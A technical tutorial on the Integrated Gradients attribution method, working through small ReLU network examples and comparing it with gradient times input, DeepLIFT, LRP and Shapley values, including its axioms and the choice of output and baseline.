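# Integrated Gradients on small ReLU networks: computing it, ranking input features with it, and its limits

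## What Integrated Gradients computes

Integrated Gradients is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It compares the network's output at the given input with its output at a reference input, called the baseline, and assigns each input feature a score so that the scores add up to the difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presented the method in its current form. People use the scores to debug a network, explain a recommendation, or rank the features by how much they mattered to the prediction.

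Integrated Gradients is a feature attribution method. For a model that takes in several features and returns one number, such a method gives each feature a score meant to show how much of that number the feature accounts for. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that every attribution method relies on assumptions. For Integrated Gradients, these are the choice of baseline and the choice of path from the baseline to the input.

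### A small network as a formula

A small ReLU network is a short formula, with weighted sums and one nonlinear step. The step is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each hidden unit multiplies every input feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies the ReLU to the total. A network with one hidden layer of m units then takes a weighted sum of their outputs:

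F(x) = c + v₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₘ ReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ)

Here x is the list of feature values, and w₁·x is the first unit's weighted sum of them.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, use an example small enough to work by hand. Two units read a person's age and yearly income (in thousands of dollars) and return a loan-approval score and an insurance-like premium:

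approval = ReLU(−1.7 × age + 1.0 × income + 3)

premium = ReLU(2.0 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

The applicant is 20 years old, earns 30, and expects to earn 50 at age 30. Over those ten years, the approval score rises from 0 to 2 and the premium falls from 4 to 0. How much of each change is due to age, and how much to income?

### From weights to slopes

Without the ReLU, the network would be a linear model, F(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and its features would be easy to score. If feature i moves from a baseline value x'ᵢ to xᵢ, the output changes by wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ), whatever the other features do, and these amounts add up exactly to the total change in the output. This makes wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) the natural score for feature i.

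Integrated Gradients gives exactly this score on a linear model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) fitted a linear classifier to features from inside the language model GPT-2 Small and found that three attribution methods reduced to the same formula. To compare the methods, they added a network with a single layer of 32 ReLU units, where the methods gave different scores, with rank correlations between them ranging from 0.42 to 0.80.

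The slope of a network F in feature i, written ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these slopes at one input. In a linear model, each slope is the feature's weight. A ReLU network has no single weight for each feature, so the gradient looks like the obvious replacement, and *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) takes it as its starting point. The simplest score based on the gradient is gradient times input, which multiplies the slope at the input by the feature's value.

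### Where the slope at the input fails

The trouble is that a slope at one point ignores everything that happened on the way there. The 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues has a network with one feature and one ReLU that makes the point:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. At 0 the output is 1 − 1 = 0. The output rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1, where the ReLU becomes zero, and then stays at 1. The output is therefore 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, and x is the only feature that could have raised it. But the slope at 2 is zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of zero.

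This flattening is called saturation, and it also occurs in the loan network. At age 30 and income 50, the premium unit is off and both of its slopes are zero, although the premium has just dropped by 4. The approval unit is on at that point, and slope times change overestimates the rise in the approval score. It gives −17 for age and +20 for income, a total of 3, but the score rose by only 2. The applicant spent the early part of those ten years in the flat region, where the score didn't change, and the slope at the end doesn't reflect that.

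Saturation is common, at least in large image models. In a 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues gradually brightened thirty random photographs from black to full brightness and recorded the output of the image classifier GoogLeNet. The output flattened for every photograph, and for most of them it did so at about a fifth of full brightness. In a photograph of a reflex camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score for "reflex camera" from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so those pixels were not helping the prediction.

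### The formula

Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along the way from the baseline. For an input x and a baseline x', the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dα

The factor in front of the integral is the change in feature i. The point x' + α(x − x') moves in a straight line from the baseline at α = 0 to the input at α = 1, and the integral averages the slope in feature i along this line. The score is therefore the change in the feature times the average slope, which is the linear model's score with this average in place of the weight. It is in the units of the output, and is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

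For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the points on the line are 2α. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The average slope is therefore 0.5. The feature changes by 2, so its score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

The loan network works the same way with two features. The approval unit is off for the first third of the path and on for the rest, so its average slopes are two-thirds of its weights. The premium unit is on for the first two-thirds of the path and then off, so its average slopes are also two-thirds of its weights.

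| Feature | Change | Average slope, approval | Score, approval | Average slope, premium | Score, premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +10 | −1.13 | −11.33 | +1.33 | +13.33 |
| Income | +20 | +0.67 | +13.33 | −0.87 | −17.33 |
| Sum | | | +2.00 | | −4.00 |

A single feature's attribution can be far larger than the total change in the output. Age and income move the approval score in opposite directions, and their attributions mostly cancel, leaving the 2-point change.

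The path from baseline to input is a straight line, so all features move together, each covering the same fraction of its own distance at any moment. A different path between the same endpoints generally gives different scores. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows this with the function F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). With x₁ on the horizontal axis, the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it, within the unit square. The straight line cuts the square in half and gives each feature 0.5, as one would want for two features with interchangeable roles. A path below the diagonal gives x₁ a lower score than x₂.

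### Completeness

The sums in the last row of the table are no accident. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x'), a property with the name completeness, and the proof takes two lines. Write g(α) = F(x' + α(x − x')) for the output at the point α of the path. Then

g'(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ (the chain rule)

F(x) − F(x') = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g'(α) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) (the fundamental theorem of calculus)

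Completeness matters most when someone uses the model's output as a quantity. The 2017 paper gives the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data. Each feature's score is then an amount of money, and the customer can check that the scores add up to the difference between their premium and the baseline premium. The effects measured by resetting one feature at a time to its baseline value need not add up this way. In the loan network, this method gives age (reset to 20) an effect of −17 on the approval score and income (reset to 30) an effect of +2. These effects sum to −15, but the output rose by 2 from the baseline.

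Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, though. A rule that assigned the entire change to the first feature in the list would also satisfy it. The resets rank age above income and Integrated Gradients reverses that order, but completeness gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

### Kinks

The proof assumes that F has a slope to integrate, but a ReLU network has none at some inputs. The slope of a unit's output jumps where the unit's weighted sum is exactly zero, and the set of inputs where this happens is the unit's kink. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the kink is the point x = 1, and for the approval unit it is a straight line in the plane of ages and incomes.

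Sundararajan and colleagues handled this in 2017 by requiring only that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which means everywhere except on a set of zero size. Lerma and Lucas pointed out that this condition is too weak. The Cantor staircase is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 but has zero slope at almost every point, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. Their corrected condition requires F to be Lipschitz, which means that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves, and to be differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

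ReLU networks always meet the first condition and nearly always meet the second. A straight path normally crosses the kinks at a finite number of points, which don't affect the integral. The exception is a path that runs along a kink. For example, the function max(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, has its kink on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the whole path lies on that diagonal, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the scores then do not exist.

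Outside such cases, the definition still holds despite the kinks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also show that the scores of a ReLU network agree with those of its smooth approximations, in which softplus, a ReLU with a rounded corner, replaces every unit. Theorems that require the gradient itself to be continuous do not apply directly to ReLU networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) covers ReLU networks only by using a smoothed copy of the network.

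### Origins in cost sharing

The formula is older than its use on neural networks. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory of value for games with very many small players, and economists used it to derive a rule for splitting the cost of a joint project when that cost depends on every participant's demand. Each participant pays their demand times the average marginal cost of that demand as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their full size. Replacing the demands with input features and the cost with a network's output gives Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

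Sun and Sundararajan applied the idea to small polynomials in 2011. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* applied it to deep networks five years later, first examining the gradients of dimmed images one by one and then integrating over all of them. The 2017 paper focused on the straight path and argued for the method from a list of desirable properties. Some of that argument has since needed correction. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that this is partly because theorems about cost functions don't carry over to machine-learning models as easily as the formula does.

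### Why small networks are a good place to study it

In a large model, the integral is usually estimated from a sample of points along the path. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses another method partly because, on language models, this estimate takes many passes through the network and is still imprecise. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exact scores for three image classifiers and found that the usual sampling procedure was off by 25 to 45 per cent on average. Exact scores are possible because the slopes of a ReLU network change along the path only when a unit switches on or off, so the integral becomes a finite sum. For a network with a handful of units, that sum can be computed by hand.

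In a small network, one can also compare the scores with the weights. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves that in a network with a single smooth unit, each score is proportional to weight times change in feature. The same holds for the approval unit, which uses a ReLU. Its values of weight times change are −17 and +20, and the scores are two-thirds of these. A single unit therefore cannot alter the order of the features. The ranking can differ from what a single set of weights would give only when several units switch at different points of the path. Even then, the network is linear between the switches, with weights that can be written down, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proposes these local linear models as a form of ground truth for attribution.

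Attribution research mostly lacks ground truth. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms in 2017 because every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. Training a network on artificial data with known relevant features does not solve this problem, because the network may not use all of those features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network that reached 100 per cent accuracy on such data while ignoring the objects in the centre of the image, half of what they had designed it to use. An attribution method that gave those objects a score of zero would have described the network correctly but been marked wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead set the weights by hand, so that they knew what the network used. If a method fails on a network like that, the fault is in the method, though passing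 on a few hand-built networks does not prove that it will work on trained ones.

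## Integrated Gradients compared with other attribution methods

Integrated Gradients and other feature attribution methods all take little compute on a small network, so the choice among them depends mainly on what their scores mean.

### Four alternatives

Gradient times input scores a feature by multiplying its value by the slope at the input. It uses no baseline, and it needs one forward pass through the network to compute the output and one backward pass to compute all the slopes.

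DeepLIFT compares the input with a baseline, as Integrated Gradients does, but uses only the two endpoints. For each hidden unit, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in the unit's weighted sum. It uses these ratios in place of slopes in the backward pass, then multiplies each feature's result by the change in that feature. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x'), and computing them takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

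Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output F(x) backwards, one layer at a time. Each unit divides the amount it receives among its inputs, usually in proportion to how much each one added to its weighted sum, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. This takes one forward and one backward pass. LRP has several rules for this division, which treat bias terms differently.

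Shapley values come from game theory. Start with every feature at its baseline value, switch the features to their input values one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature i switches. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of this change over all n! orders of the n features:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S and i) − F(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, and |S| is the number of features in S. F(S) is the output when the features in S are at their input values and the rest are at the baseline. The fraction in front is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

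Many orders share the same intermediate points, so the exact calculation takes 2ⁿ evaluations of the network rather than n!. Sarpong and Commey call this generally infeasible above 20 features. SHAP tools instead estimate the values from a sample, and often average over many data points rather than using the single baseline in the formula above.

According to Sundararajan and colleagues, the usual sampling method for Integrated Gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. They objected that Shapley values require too much computation for images with 10,000 pixels, but this objection doesn't apply to a network with ten inputs, where exact Shapley values take only 1,024 network evaluations.

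### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues compared the methods on this pair of networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in where the constant −1 appears. If x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) are equal. If x₁ is below 1, the outer unit's weighted sum is zero or negative in both networks, so both output 0. The networks therefore compute the same function, and training could produce either one.

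The output of both f and g rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). The points on the straight path between them are (3α, α), with α going from 0 to 1. In f, the outer unit's weighted sum is 3α − 1 − α = 2α − 1, so the unit is on only for the second half of the path. There the slope is +1 in x₁ and −1 in x₂, so the slopes average 0.5 and −0.5 over the whole path. The Integrated Gradients scores are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. In g, the inner unit for x₁ switches on at α = 1/3, but the outer unit stays off until α = 1/2. On this path, g therefore has the same slopes as f wherever they exist, and its scores are also 1.5 and −0.5.

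DeepLIFT gives different scores for the two networks. In f, each inner unit's output changes as much as its weighted sum, so the ratio of output change to weighted-sum change is 1. The outer unit's weighted sum goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1/2. The scores are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for x₁ and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5 for x₂. In g, the weighted sum of the inner unit for x₁ goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, a ratio of 2/3. The outer unit's weighted sum and output both go from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1. The scores are 3 × 2/3 = 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

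In f, the constant is in the outer unit and lowers the ratio for both features, while in g it affects only x₁. Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule does not hold for ratios of this kind. However, the two sides of the formula they print for this are equal, since the middle terms cancel. The failure arises only when two features feed into the same unit.

LRP fails in the same way if it gives the constants no share of the output. The inner units of f add 3 and −1 to the outer sum, so LRP splits the output of 1 into 1.5 and −0.5. The inner units of g add 2 and −1, so LRP splits the same output into 2 and −1. If the constants do get a share, the inputs receive 3 and −1 in both networks, the same as with gradient times input.

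Integrated Gradients is preferable to DeepLIFT here because it is implementation invariant. Anyone who ranks features to learn how the output depends on them will not want the ranking to change with where a constant appears in the network. Dependence on the implementation is less of a fault for someone studying the mechanism inside one particular network. DeepLIFT also agrees with Integrated Gradients on some networks, including any with a single ReLU unit.

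### When the output needs both features

Shapley values depend only on the network's outputs, so they too are the same for f and g. At this input, they also equal the Integrated Gradients scores. The two methods give different scores on another example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). A ReLU network can compute this function as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

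On the straight path, x₂ is always three times x₁, so the output min(x₁, x₂) equals x₁. Its slope is 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, and Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1 and 0. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be switched from the baseline to the input. If x₁ switches first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0 and rises only when x₂ switches. In the other order, it rises only when x₁ switches. Each feature therefore gets 0.5.

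| Method | Cost | f at (3, 1) | g at (3, 1) | min at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 1, 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward pass | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| LRP, no share for constants | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley values | 2ⁿ forward passes | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20–300 gradients if sampled | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1, 0 |

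Integrated Gradients assumes that the features grow together, in proportion, and credits whichever feature the output is responding to at each point, whereas Shapley values assume that each feature is either wholly absent or wholly present. Sundararajan and colleagues described the choice between the two results as somewhat subjective.

Integrated Gradients assigns x₂ zero because x₂ is never the limiting feature on the path from the baseline to the input. The prediction still depends on x₂, since resetting it to its baseline would take the output from 1 to 0. In a ranking, readers could easily mistake the zero for a sign that x₂ is irrelevant.

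Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree in a similar way on a single ReLU unit. Let F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), again with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). The sum x₁ + x₂ reaches 3 at α = 3/4, so the unit is on for the last quarter of the path. Integrated Gradients therefore assigns 0.25 to x₁ and 0.75 to x₂, which ranks x₂ first. Neither feature turns the unit on by itself, so the Shapley values are tied at 0.5 each.

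Integrated Gradients is the better choice for finding which features the output responded to as all of them moved from baseline to input. Shapley values are better suited to questions about presence and absence, such as whether the model could have made the same prediction without a certain feature.

The choice between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also depends on the kind of data. Shapley values require outputs for mixtures of baseline and input, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that mixtures unlike the training data would distort the scores. In the loan network, the mixtures are a 20-year-old earning 50 and a 30-year-old earning 30. The straight path used by Integrated Gradients passes through more ordinary cases, such as a 25-year-old earning 40. With yes/no features, Shapley values can have the advantage because they use only 0 and 1, while the straight path includes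 values such as 0.5 that no real case has.

### The axioms

The axioms of the 2017 paper are properties that any good attribution method should have. Besides completeness and implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues used these four:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend gets a score of zero.
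- Linearity: the scores of a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input, they get equal scores.

Gradient times input violates Sensitivity because of saturation. Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two older methods for images, also violate it because they discard negative signals when propagating back through a ReLU. For example, changing the input of f from (3, 0) to (3, 1) changes only x₂ and lowers the output from 2 to 1, but both methods give x₂ a score of zero.

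Linearity makes hand calculation easier because the output of a network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of its hidden units. One can attribute each unit's output to the input features separately, then add up the attributions using the same weights.

A path method follows a curve from the baseline to the input. At each small step, it multiplies the slope in a feature by that feature's movement, and it adds up these products to get the feature's score. Integrated Gradients is the path method that uses a straight line. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues argued for it in two steps. They first claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, which they took from a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. They then claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

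They also conceded that an average of several path methods satisfies the same axioms. Shapley values are such an average, taken over the n! orders in which the n features can be switched from their baseline values to their input values. Each order is a path along the edges of the box between baseline and input. So even if both steps were correct, the axioms would exclude Shapley values only if a method were also required to use a single path.

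### Why the uniqueness claim is false as stated

The first step fails because networks differ from cost functions. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that Friedman's theorem has conditions that networks do not meet. A cost function is zero when nobody demands anything and never falls when someone demands more, and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature increases, so its attribution scores must be allowed to be negative.

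Without the ban on negative shares, paths that double back become possible. Lundstrom and colleagues give an example with F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). Only x₁ differs between the two points, and the output is 0 at both. Their path takes a detour:

1. From (0, 0) to (0, 1), the output stays at 0 and neither feature earns anything.
2. From (0, 1) to (1, 1), x₁ raises the output from 0 to 1 and earns +1.
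3. From (1, 1) to (1, 0), x₂ lowers the output back to 0 and earns −1.

The scores are 1 and −1. They satisfy completeness, and this path method also satisfies linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. But x₂ gets a score of −1 even though it starts and ends at the same value. The function min(x₁, x₂) gives the same scores on this detour, so the problem also arises in ReLU networks.

Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which each feature moves in one direction or stays constant. If a function never decreases when a feature increases, no monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0), or average of such paths, can produce a negative score. The detour therefore satisfies the axioms but lies outside the family that was supposed to contain every method that satisfies them.

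Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, to exclude it. The axiom says that if the output never falls when any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value, however far the other features have moved, then no feature gets a negative score. This is hard to object to. If a higher income and a lower age can each only raise an approval score, then an applicant who is younger and has a higher income than the baseline should not get a negative score for either feature.

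With this axiom, the first step works for averages of monotone path methods. The proof turns a network into something like a cost function:

1. Add a linear function c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ to F, steep enough that the total never falls on the way from baseline to input.
2. Non-decreasing positivity now rules out negative scores for the total. Friedman's theorem applies, after a shift that puts the baseline at zero, and the scores must be an average over monotone paths.
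3. By linearity, subtract the scores of the linear function, which are cᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) on every path. The scores of F are what remains, averaged over the same paths.

This proof requires F to have a continuous gradient. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks, provided the scores exist and the paths do not run along kinks. When they wrote, it was still an open question whether the original axioms, without the new one, allow a method that is not an average over paths.

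### What singles out the straight path

The second step also has a gap. Symmetry applies only to two features with the same baseline value and the same input value. Age and income in the loan example differ in both, so symmetry doesn't restrict the path. Lerma and Lucas wrote down a rule that uses the straight line whenever symmetry applies and a curve otherwise, and it satisfies the axiom in every case. They call it artificial and see no reason to use it, but it shows that symmetry alone is too weak to require the straight line. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also relies on this freedom to choose the path, since methods with other paths keep all the 2017 axioms except possibly symmetry.

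Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with affine scale invariance, the axiom that scores should not depend on units of measurement. For example, converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius should leave the scores unchanged if the network, baseline and input are adjusted to match. We can then choose units in which every feature that changes goes from 0 to 1. Because these features have equal endpoints, symmetry applies to each pair and forces them to move together along the diagonal. Converting back to the original units turns the diagonal into the straight line from baseline to input. Integrated Gradients is therefore the only method that uses a single monotone path and satisfies both axioms.

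That result still assumes a single path. Other results in the same paper drop this assumption and exclude Shapley values by adding a stronger axiom. One such axiom, proportionality, requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients divides the output between the features in the ratio 1:3, as proportionality requires, while Shapley values divide it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality makes more sense for investors in the same project than for the inputs of a model.

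Symmetric monotonicity is more clearly useful for ranking. For a single network, it means that if the output is at least as steep in feature j as in feature i everywhere between baseline and input, then j's score per unit of change is at least as high as i's. In the same example, the two slopes are equal everywhere. Integrated Gradients gives both features 0.25 per unit, but Shapley values give x₁ 0.5 per unit and x₂ only 0.17. For smooth functions, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies symmetric monotonicity, completeness, dummy and linearity. For ReLU networks, one can add non-decreasing positivity or use a version of symmetric monotonicity that does not need slopes at the kinks.

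The last characterisation starts from products of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at the input (2, 2) with a baseline of zero, Shapley values give each feature half of the output, since the output is zero if either feature is at its baseline. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the output and x₂ 1/101, in proportion to their exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split naive. They show that dividing products in proportion to the exponents, together with a continuity condition, determines the scores for every function with a convergent Taylor series.

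These theorems establish which properties Integrated Gradients has, but not whether those properties suit the user's question. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, because no cost-sharing rule satisfies every desirable property. The axioms in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) allow only one formula for the scores once someone has chosen a smooth path, but they leave the choice of path open.

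### Changing the coordinates

Another argument for the straight path comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output. Researchers in this field also apply Integrated Gradients between hidden layers, with a layer's activations as the features. These activations form a vector, which researchers can describe using any set of axes. The argument is that a good method should give consistent answers whichever axes they pick.

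*Interpretability*, a short post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, turns this into an axiom. If the baseline is zero and the axes are rotated so that the activation vector lies along one of them, the component along that axis should receive all the attribution, and the others, which are zero, should receive none. The post sketches a proof that only Integrated Gradients satisfies both this axiom and the four from Friedman's theorem. The sketch relies on the uncorrected version of that theorem, so it too needs non-decreasing positivity or something similar.

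The axiom as worded also has a problem. After the rotation, every component but one has the same value at the baseline and at the input. Shapley values give such components zero because switching them between the two changes nothing. All monotone path methods also give them zero, because a monotone path cannot change a component and then return it to its starting value. All these methods therefore satisfy the axiom if they are applied afresh in the new coordinates. The axiom favours the straight line only if the path chosen in the old coordinates must also be used in the new ones.

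A different test does separate Integrated Gradients from Shapley values. For F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the output is 1 and both methods give each feature 1/3. Replacing x₂ and x₃ with their sum s and their difference d, which is a rotation up to scale, changes the function to ReLU(x₁ + s − 2) and the input to x₁ = 1, s = 2, d = 0. Integrated Gradients still gives x₁ a score of 1/3, with 2/3 for s. Shapley values now give x₁ and s 1/2 each, so the score of x₁ rises by 50 per cent although x₁ itself has not changed.

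This supports Integrated Gradients wherever the choice of features is somewhat arbitrary, as it normally is in a hidden layer. The choice is also somewhat arbitrary in tables where someone could have recorded two debts separately or as a total. This matters less for age and income, because nobody would replace them with rotated combinations of the two.

Readers of the post raised more basic objections. One doubted that attribution needs completeness and thought no sensible method could provide it. Apollo Research replied that scores without completeness or a similar bound hardly count as attributions. Another reader asked whether resetting a component to its baseline would be faster. It is faster for one output and a few inputs, since it takes one extra forward pass per feature, and it directly shows what happens without that feature. Integrated Gradients is faster for computing the scores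 between all pairs of components in two large layers.

A change of coordinates can also move the zero point. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) tests how this affects attribution scores by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the network so its outputs stay the same. Gradient times input gave different scores for the two versions. Whether the Integrated Gradients scores changed depended on the reference point and the kind of shift.

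In the loan network, for the applicant aged 30 with an income of 50, gradient times input on the approval score gives −51 for age and +50 for income, so age ranks first by size. If we record age as years since 18 and adjust the constant to match, the scores become −20.4 and +50, and income ranks first. Integrated Gradients gives −11.33 and +13.33 in both versions if we shift the baseline along with the data. With a baseline of zero in both versions, Integrated Gradients gives −51 and +50 in the first and about −1.4 and +3.4 in the second. The order changes because zero represents a newborn without income in the first version and an 18-year-old without income in the second.

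## Choosing the output and the baseline

Before computing any scores, we need to choose a baseline and an output. We have to choose the output because F must be a single number and a classifier usually produces more than one.

### Logit or probability

For a network that predicts a quantity, such as an insurance premium, F is simply that quantity. A yes/no classifier first computes a logit z, which can be any number, and then converts it into a probability p with the sigmoid function:

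p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 3.5 to about 0.97. Beyond that the curve is nearly flat, so further increases in the logit barely move the probability. By the chain rule, the slope of the probability in feature i is

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂z/∂xᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when p = 0.5, and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Integrated Gradients on the probability therefore gives little weight to the parts of the path where p is near 0 or 1.

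If the slopes of the logit stay the same along the whole path, this factor shrinks every score in the same proportion and the ranking doesn't change. The ranking can change if hidden units switch on or off along the way. Take this network as the logit:

F(x₁, x₂) = 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₂)

With the input (2, 1.5) and the baseline (0, 0), the logit rises from 0 to 3.5, and the scores are 2 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. To score the probability instead, we can split the path at its midpoint, where x₁ reaches 1 and its unit switches on:

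1. On the first half, only x₂ raises the logit, from 0 to 0.75. The probability goes from 0.500 to 0.679, and x₂ gets the whole increase of 0.179.
2. On the second half, x₁ adds 2 to the logit and x₂ adds 0.75. The probability goes from 0.679 to 0.971, and the features share this increase in the ratio 2 to 0.75, which gives x₁ 0.212 and x₂ 0.080.

The totals are 0.212 for x₁ and 0.259 for x₂, so x₂ now ranks first. Most of the rise due to x₁ comes late on the path, where the sigmoid is flattening.

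For ranking features, the logit is usually the better choice. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) used it on tabular data in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* because the sigmoid saturates, and they considered the resulting scores more stable and informative. Sarpong and Commey take the logit of the target class as F throughout their survey. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that, on image classifiers, methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, while methods based on class activation maps did better with probabilities.

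The probability is the right output if the question is about the probability. Its scores are in percentage points, which are easier to explain to an applicant than logits. But if the baseline has a logit of 5 and the input has a logit of 10, the probability rises by less than one percentage point, and the scores sum to only that much.

### More than two classes

A classifier with several classes computes one logit per class and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

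p_c = e^(z_c) / Σₖ e^(zₖ)

Only the differences between the logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same term to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that altering an image classifier in this way can strongly distort the heatmaps computed from its logits. With Integrated Gradients, adding 5x₁ to every logit adds 5(x₁ − x'₁) to the score of x₁ for every class, which could put x₁ at the top of the ranking without changing the predictions. This doesn't contradict implementation invariance, because the original and altered networks compute different logits.

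*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for using the probabilities because training compares them, not the logits, with the correct answers. A third option is the difference between two logits, z_a − z_b, which equals the logarithm of p_a/p_b. Any term shared by all classes cancels, and no softmax flattens the difference. This option requires the user to choose the second class, and the scores explain why the network favours class a over class b. With only two classes, the difference is the logit of the yes/no classifier.

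The class must also stay fixed along the path, because the network's top class at the baseline may differ from its top class at the input. The tabular benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses the class predicted at the input for the whole path, so that completeness holds. If code picked the top class again at every step, the scores would add up to the change in the highest output, even if that output belonged to different classes at the baseline and the input.

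### The baseline sets the question

The network F = 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₂) also illustrates the effect of the baseline. F is again the logit, and the input is still (2, 1.5), where F = 3.5.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| (1.5, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each feature acts through its own unit, so its score is the change in its own term from the baseline to the input. For x₁, that term is 2 at the input and 0, 1 or 2 at the baseline. Shapley values would give the same scores, and so would any other path on which each feature moves in one direction. The scores differ between rows only because the baselines differ.

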